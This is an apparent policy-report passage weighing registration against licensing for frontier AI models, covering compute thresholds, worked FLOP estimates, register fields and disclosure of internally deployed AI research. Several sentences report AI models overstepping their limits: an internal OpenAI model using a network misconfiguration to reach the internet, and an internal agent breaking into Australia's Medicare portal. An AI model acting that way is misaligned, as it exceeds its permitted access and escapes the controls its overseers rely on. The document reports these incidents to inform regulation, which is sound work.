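The longest acceptable wait for a licence depends on what the wait achieves. In the earlier worked example, test results saved 1.75 units per model if officials could delay the models they flagged, with each delay counted as a loss of 10 units. The results saved nothing if officials had no power to intervene. A licence based on the same tests would give officials that power but make every model wait. It would therefore be better than a register without that power only if the loss from the routine wait were less than 1.75 units per model. If a two-month delay loses 10 units, and the loss rises evenly with time,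 the office would have to answer most applications within about ten days.

A licence might come closer to that speed if it covered routine updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in their first application, so they don't have to apply again for each one. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach would transfer easily to frontier models, because a medical device has a narrow purpose that officials can judge changes against.

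Registration may also do less than licensing to protect established companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. Leading AI companies have asked for licensing too. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman called on Congress in 2023 to create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president made a similar appeal.

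The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan saw companies' lobbying for licensing as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their advantage. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they warned that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would depend on the same few models, so criminals could exploit a single flaw across all those apps.

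Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. These figures suggest that an application fee would keep nobody out of the market, but waiting for a licence could. A newcomer may have nothing to sell while officials consider its model, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous one. A long registration form would also disadvantage newcomers, though less severely, which is a reason to keep the form short.

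Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that governments could not enforce licensing for long. They estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for two months. As the cost of training a model with a given ability falls, more people can afford to do so than officials can monitor, so licensing would work for a few years at most.

The argument that licensing is easy to evade is in tension with the argument that it reduces competition, since a licence that anyone can evade doesn't protect incumbents much. Both could be partly true if honest newcomers stayed out and criminals ignored the law. A delay of a few years might still be worthwhile if people used it to replace vulnerable encryption or strengthen other defences. Registration is also open to evasion, because a developer willing to train a model without a licence is unlikely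 to register it.

### Changing course later

A legislature can end a register more easily than a licensing agency if AI proves less dangerous than expected, because fewer people have an interest in keeping the register. In 2010, after scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, some people worried that amateurs would build dangerous germs and called for urgent regulation. Guha and colleagues recall that most amateur biologists turned out to be still learning the basics. A licensing agency founded that year might well have survived after this became clear, because its staff and licence holders would have had reasons to defend it.

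But a law that is easy to repeal can be repealed while it is still needed. President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in a day, before the public had learned anything from it. A statute with a fixed review date offers some protection against both repealing a register too early and keeping it too long. Legislators would have to look at the results before deciding whether to keep it, and a new president could not cancel it alone.

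A review is useful only if the register has produced evidence by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the main task of frontier regulation for now is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks before dangerous properties are obvious. Guha and colleagues describe two ways a register could help produce this evidence. It would give each model a fixed identity, so that officials could tell when several incident reports concerned the same system. Developers could also be required to record their planned tests before running them, as sponsors of clinical trials do, which would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing result.

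A licence may produce better evidence, though. Drug companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas the register that McKernon and colleagues propose would collect only the results of tests that developers had chosen to run. A government could narrow this gap in evidence by requiring particular tests as part of registration, without making release depend on the results. Companies would then have less reason to train models to do well on the official tests, but also less reason to test thoroughly.

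### Harms that a filing cannot stop

The best argument for a licence is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody who has copied them can keep using them, whatever the government later decides. If the company registered the model the day before, officials would have had only one day to find another law that let them intervene. The usual reply is that the government has other powers, which is an adequate answer when a model runs only on the developer's computers. Export controls ended public access to Fable and Mythos, but they could not have done so if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

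Some harms occur before a model is released. Guha and colleagues explain that people propose licences for development, as well as for release, because a model may be stolen, leak during a small trial, or never be intended for release. In September 2026, according to Lorica, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A licence to release would have come too late, but a licence to train might have helped if it had required an inspector to check the network first.

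A register may also reassure people without protecting them. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results to a federal database, but a study cited by Guha and colleagues found that almost 55 percent of the trials it sampled were in violation. Officials could have imposed penalties of thousands of dollars a day but had avoided doing so. A customer who sees that an AI model is "registered" may assume that somebody has checked it.

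Registration could create false confidence in a model if people mistake it for official approval. FDA regulations for medical devices treat any suggestion that registration amounts to approval as misleading, and an AI law could partly address the problem by copying that rule. A licence granted on weak tests could create even more false confidence, because the government itself would have vouched for the model.

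The remaining worry is that legislators who have created a register will feel they have dealt with the problem. This has some basis, since New York's legislature replaced a ban on unreasonably risky models with a duty to file company details, although nobody knows whether the ban would have become law. Delay could be harmful. In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Opponents of regulation fear instead that a register will lead to a licence. A review date with stated criteria for adding or removing powers would partly address both concerns.

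### The case against both

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have reason to resist both registration and licensing. They cannot know everyone who has retrained their model, so they cannot keep a full record of its versions or promise a licensing office that its safeguards will stay in place. Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote their paper, and registering even a small share of them could overwhelm a government office. Guha and colleagues add that much of what outsiders know about large models comes from open development and research, so a burdensome register could leave the government knowing less.

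A high compute threshold removes most of this burden, because hobbyists and universities rarely come near it. The few companies that publish frontier-scale weights would still be covered. Registration would be little work for them if they filed once at release and had no duty to track what others did with the model afterwards. A licence could amount to a ban on publishing weights if it required them to guarantee a model's behaviour after other people had changed it.

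In the United States, registration and licensing also raise questions under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts usually accept duties to report plain business facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to report on how their services might harm children, even though the state promised to keep the reports confidential. Northlake would have a weak case against giving its name and training compute, but a stronger one against a question that required it to judge whether its model could harm society.

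If publishing software is a form of speech, requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech. In 1999 an appeals panel struck down licensing rules for encryption source code on that ground, though the court later withdrew the decision. A court might protect model weights less than source code, because weights are long lists of numbers that no person can read. Until a court rules on this, requiring a licence to publish weights carries more legal risk than requiring developers to register facts about their models.

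Other critics would regulate how people use AI rather than how it is developed. Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that no single country can control which capabilities exist, because dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier development using published knowledge and chips that anyone can buy. Lorica would also apply existing law to AI in each industry by default. Guha and colleagues suggest that restricting dangerous materials may achieve more against biological weapons than restricting models that repeat what is in libraries.

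Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that rules on use can be at least as burdensome, because every business that adopts AI must comply. Rules on use also fail where the developer is the only user, as when OpenAI's internal agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. They and Koonin also disagree about how many developers a government would have to watch. Koonin's figure is hundreds of institutions, which would be very hard to supervise, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms, which would not be. Their figure is the better guide for a national law on the largest models, but Koonin's becomes more relevant as the cost of a given capability falls.

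### When each choice is better

Registration suits a government that cannot yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one but has other laws under which it can act on a warning. It also suits a government with few specialists, because a backlog of unread filings does not hold up releases as a backlog of licence applications would. Registration is suitable only if officials can still limit the harm after a model is in use, for example by having its developer switch it off.

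A licence is better where one mistake could do severe and permanent damage and an inspector can check the precaution that would prevent it. Protecting the weights against theft and isolating a dangerous model from the internet during training both fit this description. There is also a good case for requiring permission to publish the weights of a model that has already shown a dangerous ability, since officials would be acting on what the model did and would not have to trust a test that found no danger. The licensing office would need written criteria and enough staff to answer applications quickly.

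Neither registration nor licensing is the right tool if the harm comes mainly from models cheap enough for anyone to train, or from materials and uses that other laws can control more directly.

A government could register all frontier models and license only the few steps that nobody can reverse. Northlake would then file a form to offer its model through its own servers on 1 September. It would need a licence only if it later wanted to publish the weights of a model with a known dangerous ability.

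## Deciding who must register

Northlake's training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds every compute threshold described so far. The harder cases are models close to a threshold and very capable models well below one.

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*) directs the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions of covered models and developers that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well, but it has become a poor guide to which models are the most capable.

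### Estimating training compute

For the kind of model behind most chatbots, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

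Suppose a developer plans a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and well below the 10^26 threshold in American laws. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 8.3 × 10^13 tokens.

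The estimate is good enough for most purposes. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues put its training data at 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. That gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 Meta reported.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used the total instead would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had to notify the Commission.

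Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the chips used. If a chip rated at 10^15 operations per second achieves 40 percent of that speed in training, 10,000 chips would need about 104 days for the run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This method is rougher. In backslashN's forum thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips handle 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the number format could throw the estimate off by that factor.

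### Which computation counts

Developers train a model in several stages, and the law must specify which ones count. California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

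Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that when lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of the compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that the stages after pretraining used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining crosses the American threshold if later stages make up more than a tenth of its total compute.

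The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of it goes into attempts that the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates eight attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on only the best one, generation takes about 16 operations per active parameter for every 6 used in training. A rule that counted only the training would cover about a quarter of the total.

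Synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another, raises the same question. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

Even that generous rule misses most distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 10^12 active parameters, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, generates 10^12 tokens for a student, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student has 2 × 10^10 active parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, its training adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP is below every general threshold, although the student may have gained much of the capability that made the teacher worth registering.

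A law can explicitly cover models distilled from frontier models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have included any such model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A clause like this works when a company distils its own model, but a company that copies a competitor's model by collecting its answers may not know how much compute went into the original.

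Ball and Ramakrishnan list other cases that a compute threshold leaves unclear. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP that had to repeat a tenth of its work would cross 10^26 only if the repeated work counted. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor also counts as a frontier model. If states answer such questions differently, a model could count as a frontier model in one state and not in another, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept their models below the threshold.

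These disputes matter less for a register than for a licence, because a developer in doubt can file a short form and carry on. A regulator could prevent many of them by publishing a worked calculation for each common case, as tax offices do. A sensible default is to count all the computation that shaped the final model, including discarded attempts and synthetic data made for it, but to exclude computation lost in a crash.

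### Using several thresholds at once

McKernon and colleagues would not rely on total compute alone. In their example, a developer has to register a model that meets any one of four conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- the training data contained at least 10^14 tokens
- the model uses at least 10^12 active parameters when running
- training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model belongs to a high-risk field.

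The figures are meant to leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and capture the next generation. The conditions on data and size catch models that the compute condition would miss. For example, a model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens takes only 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but its developer would have to register it because of the amount of data.

The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biology, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to copy or improve themselves. A model belongs to one of these fields if its developer trained it mainly on relevant data, or if somebody has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier for newcomers.

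The last condition looked like a narrow addition in 2024, but it is now probably the most important of the four because general-purpose models have become so good at finding security flaws. It is also the hardest to limit. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens reaches 10^23 FLOP, and many models are at least that large. If any help to a novice hacker were enough to require registration, the register might fill with ordinary coding assistants. Legislators who copy this condition would need to say how much help counts and who has to demonstrate it.

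### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many "used considerably less", according to a passage that backslashN quotes. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training, so a stricter counting rule like California's would not put these models above 10^26. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms.

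The disclosure is the best evidence yet that 10^26 is too high a threshold for a register meant to list frontier models. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded it. Nesov guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 did, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If he is right, a register with that threshold would have left out Opus 4.6, which the UK's AI Security Institute considered important enough to test.

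Officials would at least have known about Anthropic from its largest models, but a company that made only efficient models could reach the frontier without registering.

The gap is likely to widen. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods introduced since then need a third as much compute for the same result. On those figures, a developer using the new methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, and could train a slightly weaker model without having to register it. Fable was one of the models the Trump administration put under export controls.

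Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help for a while. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about four and a half years. If efficiency triples every year, the same drop takes about two years. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of its 2026 models would be above 10^25, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean half, which is above the lower threshold, or a twentieth, which is below it.

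Compute still matters, however. Kaplan describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with ten times the compute can use the same improved algorithms to train a much stronger model. A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to find the largest projects early, but a register needs another criterion to find efficient projects that use less compute.

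### Capability, research spending and revenue

A government could instead require registration based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a kind of trial that a developer might run, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. But the developer can run this trial only after training, so the result cannot trigger notice of a training run.

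Ordinary test scores are cheaper but give officials no obvious threshold for registration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same size everywhere on its scale. A ten-point gain may be a small improvement on one test but mark the point at which a model can run an attack alone on another.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

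A capability threshold works better as a backup to a compute threshold than as the main test. The law could require any developer that finds a listed ability in its model to register within ten days, however much compute it used to train the model. Developers could avoid registering by not testing for those abilities, so the law would also need to require some testing or let officials order it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It improved with the computing power it used while answering, which a training-compute threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding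 and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

One proposal would cover companies whose annual spending on AI research, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. OpenAI would be covered whether its next advance came from a huge model or a small one, and Anthropic would be covered along with all the models that Kaplan's statement shows a 10^26 threshold would miss. Company-based rules can also address risks not tied to a single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

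A threshold based on a company's spending on AI research could also cover the wrong companies. A small team with an excellent method might spend too little to be covered, while a carmaker developing self-driving software might spend enough without training any general-purpose model. Accountants would have to decide which salaries count as AI research. The law would also need to combine the spending of affiliated companies, or a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting itself in two. Officials would still have to decide which of the covered companies' models must be registered.

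A company's revenue is the easiest figure to check but the least informative about its models. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue test would have missed it. Revenue is better for deciding how much work to require of a company. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a scheme in which companies that meet only the compute threshold publish a high-level report and those with more than $500 million in revenue have fuller duties.

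| Basis for the line | Can a developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Partly, from chips or published model sizes | Efficient and distilled models |
| Capability | No | Only with access to the model | Dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for |
| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | Yes, if accounts list AI spending separately | Small teams with excellent methods |
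| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Usually | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell |

Who must register depends on whether the law joins its tests with "and" or "or". New York requires companies to meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a company that fails either one stays off the register. A government that mainly wants visibility should use "or". It could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research or trains a model above 10^25 FLOP. Each covered company would then list every general-purpose model above a low floor, such as 10^24 FLOP. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, but a threshold of about that size would spare universities and most start-ups, and the floor would keep minor experiments off the register.

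### Foreign and open-weight developers

A national law can reach a foreign developer that sells a service in the country, because the developer has customers and income there to lose. The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU who can receive official questions. It exempts providers of open-source models unless those models pose systemic risk.

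A foreign company that only posts its weights online may have no local office, customers or income. Officials could still register the model themselves, using whatever the developer has published. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, contained enough information for anyone to calculate the model's training compute. A law could also require registration by the first large domestic company to host the model for paying customers, although that company could only repeat public facts about the model's training.

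Open weights also make it unclear who counts as the developer after someone else modifies the model. If the original training counted towards every later version, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a laptop could have to register. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by treating the person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far beyond a student's budget. However, someone could remove a model's safeguards with little compute and not count as a new provider.

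### How many models each threshold catches

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, with 90 percent confidence in each range. They expected each year to add more models than the year before, because training runs keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed.

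These numbers may be too high. Such forecasts start from public estimates of how much compute existing models used, and Kaplan says those for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. The same doubt applies to Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A register would replace such estimates with an actual count.

A register should be able to handle even the top of the range, about 300 models over several years, since Chinese companies completed 497 filings nationally in the first ten months of 2026 alone. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected to a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".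 The forecasts suggest nothing that drastic by 2028, but Sacks is right that it would cover more companies over time. Still, a start-up would have more reason to fear the duties in a safety bill than a registration form.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Developers could not apply it themselves, because companies keep the size of their largest runs secret, so the government would have to collect the figures and announce the current threshold. The threshold would also rise with each record run and miss even more models like the efficient ones in Kaplan's statement. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that became the record, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

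SB 1047 had a similar problem. A late amendment limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, to keep cheaper models exempt as prices fell. But $100 million buys more computation as chips improve, so the compute threshold rises every year while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls.

### Who should be able to move the line

Somebody needs the power to change the threshold, because any fixed number will eventually be wrong. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that a fixed threshold may miss models it should cover and, at the same time, include models it shouldn't. A threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some frontier models, and in a few years it could also catch large models that are no longer remarkable.

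The EU lets the Commission update its thresholds, while California has considered several approaches. Under *SB 1047*, as its summary describes, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, under *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

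An annual review can easily miss important evidence. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says that the department would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026. Kaplan published his statement six months after that deadline and four weeks before the report was due. The department can still consider the statement, but if it doesn't, legislators may wait another year for advice that takes it into account.

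The main argument for California's final arrangement, which leaves the decision to legislators, is that it protects companies from an agency that keeps expanding its own authority. But changing the threshold then requires a new vote, so a bad threshold may stay in place for years. Giving an agency full discretion would be faster, but companies would have to trust that a light filing duty for a few very large firms won't become a heavier one for everybody.

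A legislature could set limits and let the agency adjust the registration thresholds within them. For example, the agency might choose any compute threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and any spending threshold between $500 million and $2 billion, after publishing its evidence and giving six months' notice. Only the legislature could go outside those ranges or add to the duties of companies on the register. The agency would also need authority to add a single model at short notice, as the European Commission has, because a small model with an alarming new ability could appear well before a new threshold took effect.

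## Deciding what an entry records and when it is updated

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats the question of what a register should contain as unsettled, and governments have made very different choices. New York will collect names and addresses, while the US Commerce Department wanted training plans and test results. McKernon and colleagues (2024) drew up a detailed list of fields, but it was meant for publicly released models. Newer proposals add questions about AI that developers use internally.

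Each field takes work when the developer fills it in and again whenever somebody checks it. An out-of-date answer can be worse than a blank, because an official may rely on it.

### The developer and its contacts

McKernon and colleagues propose that each developer register its legal and trade names, company number, legal structure, address and an emergency contact. For every version of a model, the developer would also give a unique name, the release date and whether the version is on the market or has been withdrawn. Officials need these facts to serve legal papers, reach somebody who can switch a model off, and work out which version was involved in an incident.

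A developer can supply all this in about an hour. Most of it rarely changes, but an employee's telephone number can stop working the day they leave. The number of a desk staffed around the clock will last longer, and the registration office can test it by calling at night a few times a year.

The 2024 design also lists optional items, including board members, the share of foreign ownership and major customers. Officials could use a customer list to see whom to warn about a dangerous fault. But a large provider's list would be out of date within weeks, so it makes more sense to require the developer to produce one on request.

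### Compute, hardware and data

Training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data help officials decide which rules apply to a model and forecast what future models will need. Developers already track all three. McKernon and colleagues would accept errors of up to 10 percent in compute and total parameters, and 5 percent in the number of training tokens. A finished version's figures never go out of date, but any further training produces a new version with new figures.

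Hardware details are more sensitive, because a list of data centres and their chips would help saboteurs and spies as well as a government that wanted to regulate AI through its hardware. The 2024 design therefore leaves out locations. It would have developers report the combined speed of the clusters they used, whether they run the model on their own machines or in the cloud, and the name of any cloud provider. It also suggests, less firmly, that they report the number and type of chips.

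The provider's name may be the most useful of these facts, because it gives officials someone else to call if the developer doesn't answer. It may also change the fastest, since a company can move a model from one provider to another without retraining it. The entry should therefore list the hardware used for training separately from the hardware that runs the model now.

Developers would describe their data by ticking categories on a list, such as text, video, voice recordings, genetic data and data on the toxicity of chemicals. This takes minutes, and if a developer ticks genetic data, the office knows to have a biologist read the test results. Developers would not have to disclose where the data came from or who owns the copyright. Companies guard their sources closely, partly because disclosure could expose them to lawsuits, and McKernon and colleagues feared that a dispute over disclosure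 would delay the whole register.

A bill that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) described in March would go further. It would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers of high-impact models must tell the agency and the public, including a summary of the training data, how they trained the model and whether it collects data from users. Consumers and people harmed by a model's decisions on loans or housing could use this information. The information would be less useful to an official worried about cyberattacks, so a legislature that wants to serve both groups should probably write two short forms for two agencies.

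### Architecture and openness

Under the 2024 proposal, developers would describe a model's architecture, or underlying design, by naming its general type, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, the kinds of input and output, and any important departure from standard practice. The description should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not detailed enough to copy it.

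The description of the model's design is probably the weakest field on the list. It helps officials interpret the compute figure, since an efficient design can achieve more with less compute, but few officials could judge the answer. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers might keep their descriptions vague and that new designs would soon make any fixed list of options obsolete. A shorter form could replace the field with a single question about whether the developer expects the model to be much more capable than others with the same training compute. That would address the problem with compute thresholds more directly, although a company might not know the answer before testing the model.

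Openness deserves more care, because a developer cannot shut off access to a model once people have downloaded its weights. Developers would report whether users can get the weights, the training data and the source code, and under what licence. Under the proposal, a model is open-weights if users get the weights but not the code, and open-source if they get both. A model with public code but secret weights fits none of the proposal's categories, so the register should keep the separate answers as well as the label.

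These questions take minutes to answer, but the answers go out of date if a company later publishes weights it had kept secret. Officials need to know before the company publishes them.

### Security and test results

Developers would describe how they protect the weights, the training data and the source code. An official could use the answers to decide which companies to warn about a foreign hacking campaign, or which ones a security agency should offer to help. To make the answers comparable, McKernon and colleagues recommend a standard scale, such as the security levels for model weights developed by the research organisation RAND.

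Security descriptions take specialists longer to write than most other parts of the form. They also go out of date even if the company changes nothing, because attackers find new methods. The entry should therefore record the date of the last test by outsiders and whether the company has fixed the problems they found.

The developer would report what kinds of safety tests it ran, the methods, the scores, any successful attempts to get around the safeguards, and the risks it found. Where possible, it would also give results for each test question, so that a specialist could see whether a model failed at random or always on the same kind of task. Since developers would report only tests they had already run, most of the work would be assembling the results.

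A test score applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. If someone later connects that version to better software, it may be able to do more than its entry suggests. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting results from RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research and programming skill, but note that the best models may soon score too high on both for the results to distinguish them. They also recommend tests of whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated, which would help an official decide how far to trust the other results.

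### Intended functions and monitoring after release

Developers would explain in a few plain sentences what a model is for, list any major alternative uses they had discovered, and link to public documentation. Officials can use the stated purpose of a pesticide or a medical device to work out where to look for harm. They would learn very little from "Generates text in response to prompts", which McKernon and colleagues offer as an example of an easy answer. A list of uses that the developer has blocked or limited to vetted customers would be more informative and just as easy to write. The developer would need to correct the list whenever it relaxed a restriction.

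Information on monitoring has a clearer use. The developer would list the warning signs it watches for after release, the level at which each triggers a response, and what that response is, including when it would tell the government. After an incident, an official could compare the company's actions with its stated plan. The official could also notice before an incident that a company had no plan to tell anyone. A developer that already monitors its models can copy most of this information from internal documents. Developers should update it when they change their procedures or offer the model in a new kind of product.

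### Internal use and research done by AI

The 2024 list does not cover how much of a developer's own research AI does, which was a minor question at the time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers now see AI's growing role in the leading companies' research as a sign that full automation of that research is coming. If that happens, each generation of models might help to build the next one faster.

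Governments would want to know early whether automating AI research will accelerate progress, because it affects how long they have to prepare. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a quantity, *r*, that measures whether extra research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rest on limited data and assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, holds progress back. Better estimates require figures that only companies have, in particular how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

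Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a way to collect such figures in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August. The proposal includes binding safety standards and government inspections, which make it much more demanding than a register, but its disclosure rules could be adopted on their own. Each developer would report every quarter what share of its computing power goes to research tasks that AI carries out autonomously, and what share of the results a person has examined. It would file again within four business days of discovering a material change. The rules are modelled on the reporting system for companies listed on American stock exchanges. In October the group was promoting a framework for disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose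 how they use AI* (2026).

ARI prefers computing power as the main measure because auditors can check it, whereas a company has to estimate how many hours of human work its AI has replaced. But computing power can fall while automation grows. If AI takes on 50 percent more research tasks and each task needs half as much computation, the computing power used for them falls by a quarter. Officials therefore need the estimate of human hours too, even if it is rough.

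This information also goes out of date faster than anything else in the register. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development done autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At a steady growth rate, the share would have nearly doubled every month. An entry filed in March and next checked in September would have been badly wrong for most of the summer. A rule on material changes would have caught the rise only if it defined what counts as material, such as a change of five percentage points.

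Charnock and colleagues also ask what work a particular model does inside the company, whether it runs for minutes or days without human steering, who may use it, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They count any model that does sensitive work inside the company as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. A definition limited to secret models would miss a publicly sold chatbot that also helps train its successor.

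The answers could show competitors that a company was preparing a new model, or alarm a regulator who learned how little people supervised it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the first problem by publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details, but they accept that the second will partly remain. To limit the reporting work, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* suggests that developers can generally report on only their most capable or riskiest internal model. The share of research done by AI describes a company, not a single model, so it belongs in one record for each developer rather than in every entry.

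### When to make the first filing

The information a developer can report depends on how far along its model is. Northlake trains its model from 1 March to the end of June and releases it on 1 September. Suppose its staff start using the model for their own work on 6 July.

| First filing due | Northlake's deadline | What it can report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28 February | Planned compute, hardware, security and contacts | Plans change, and there is no model to test |
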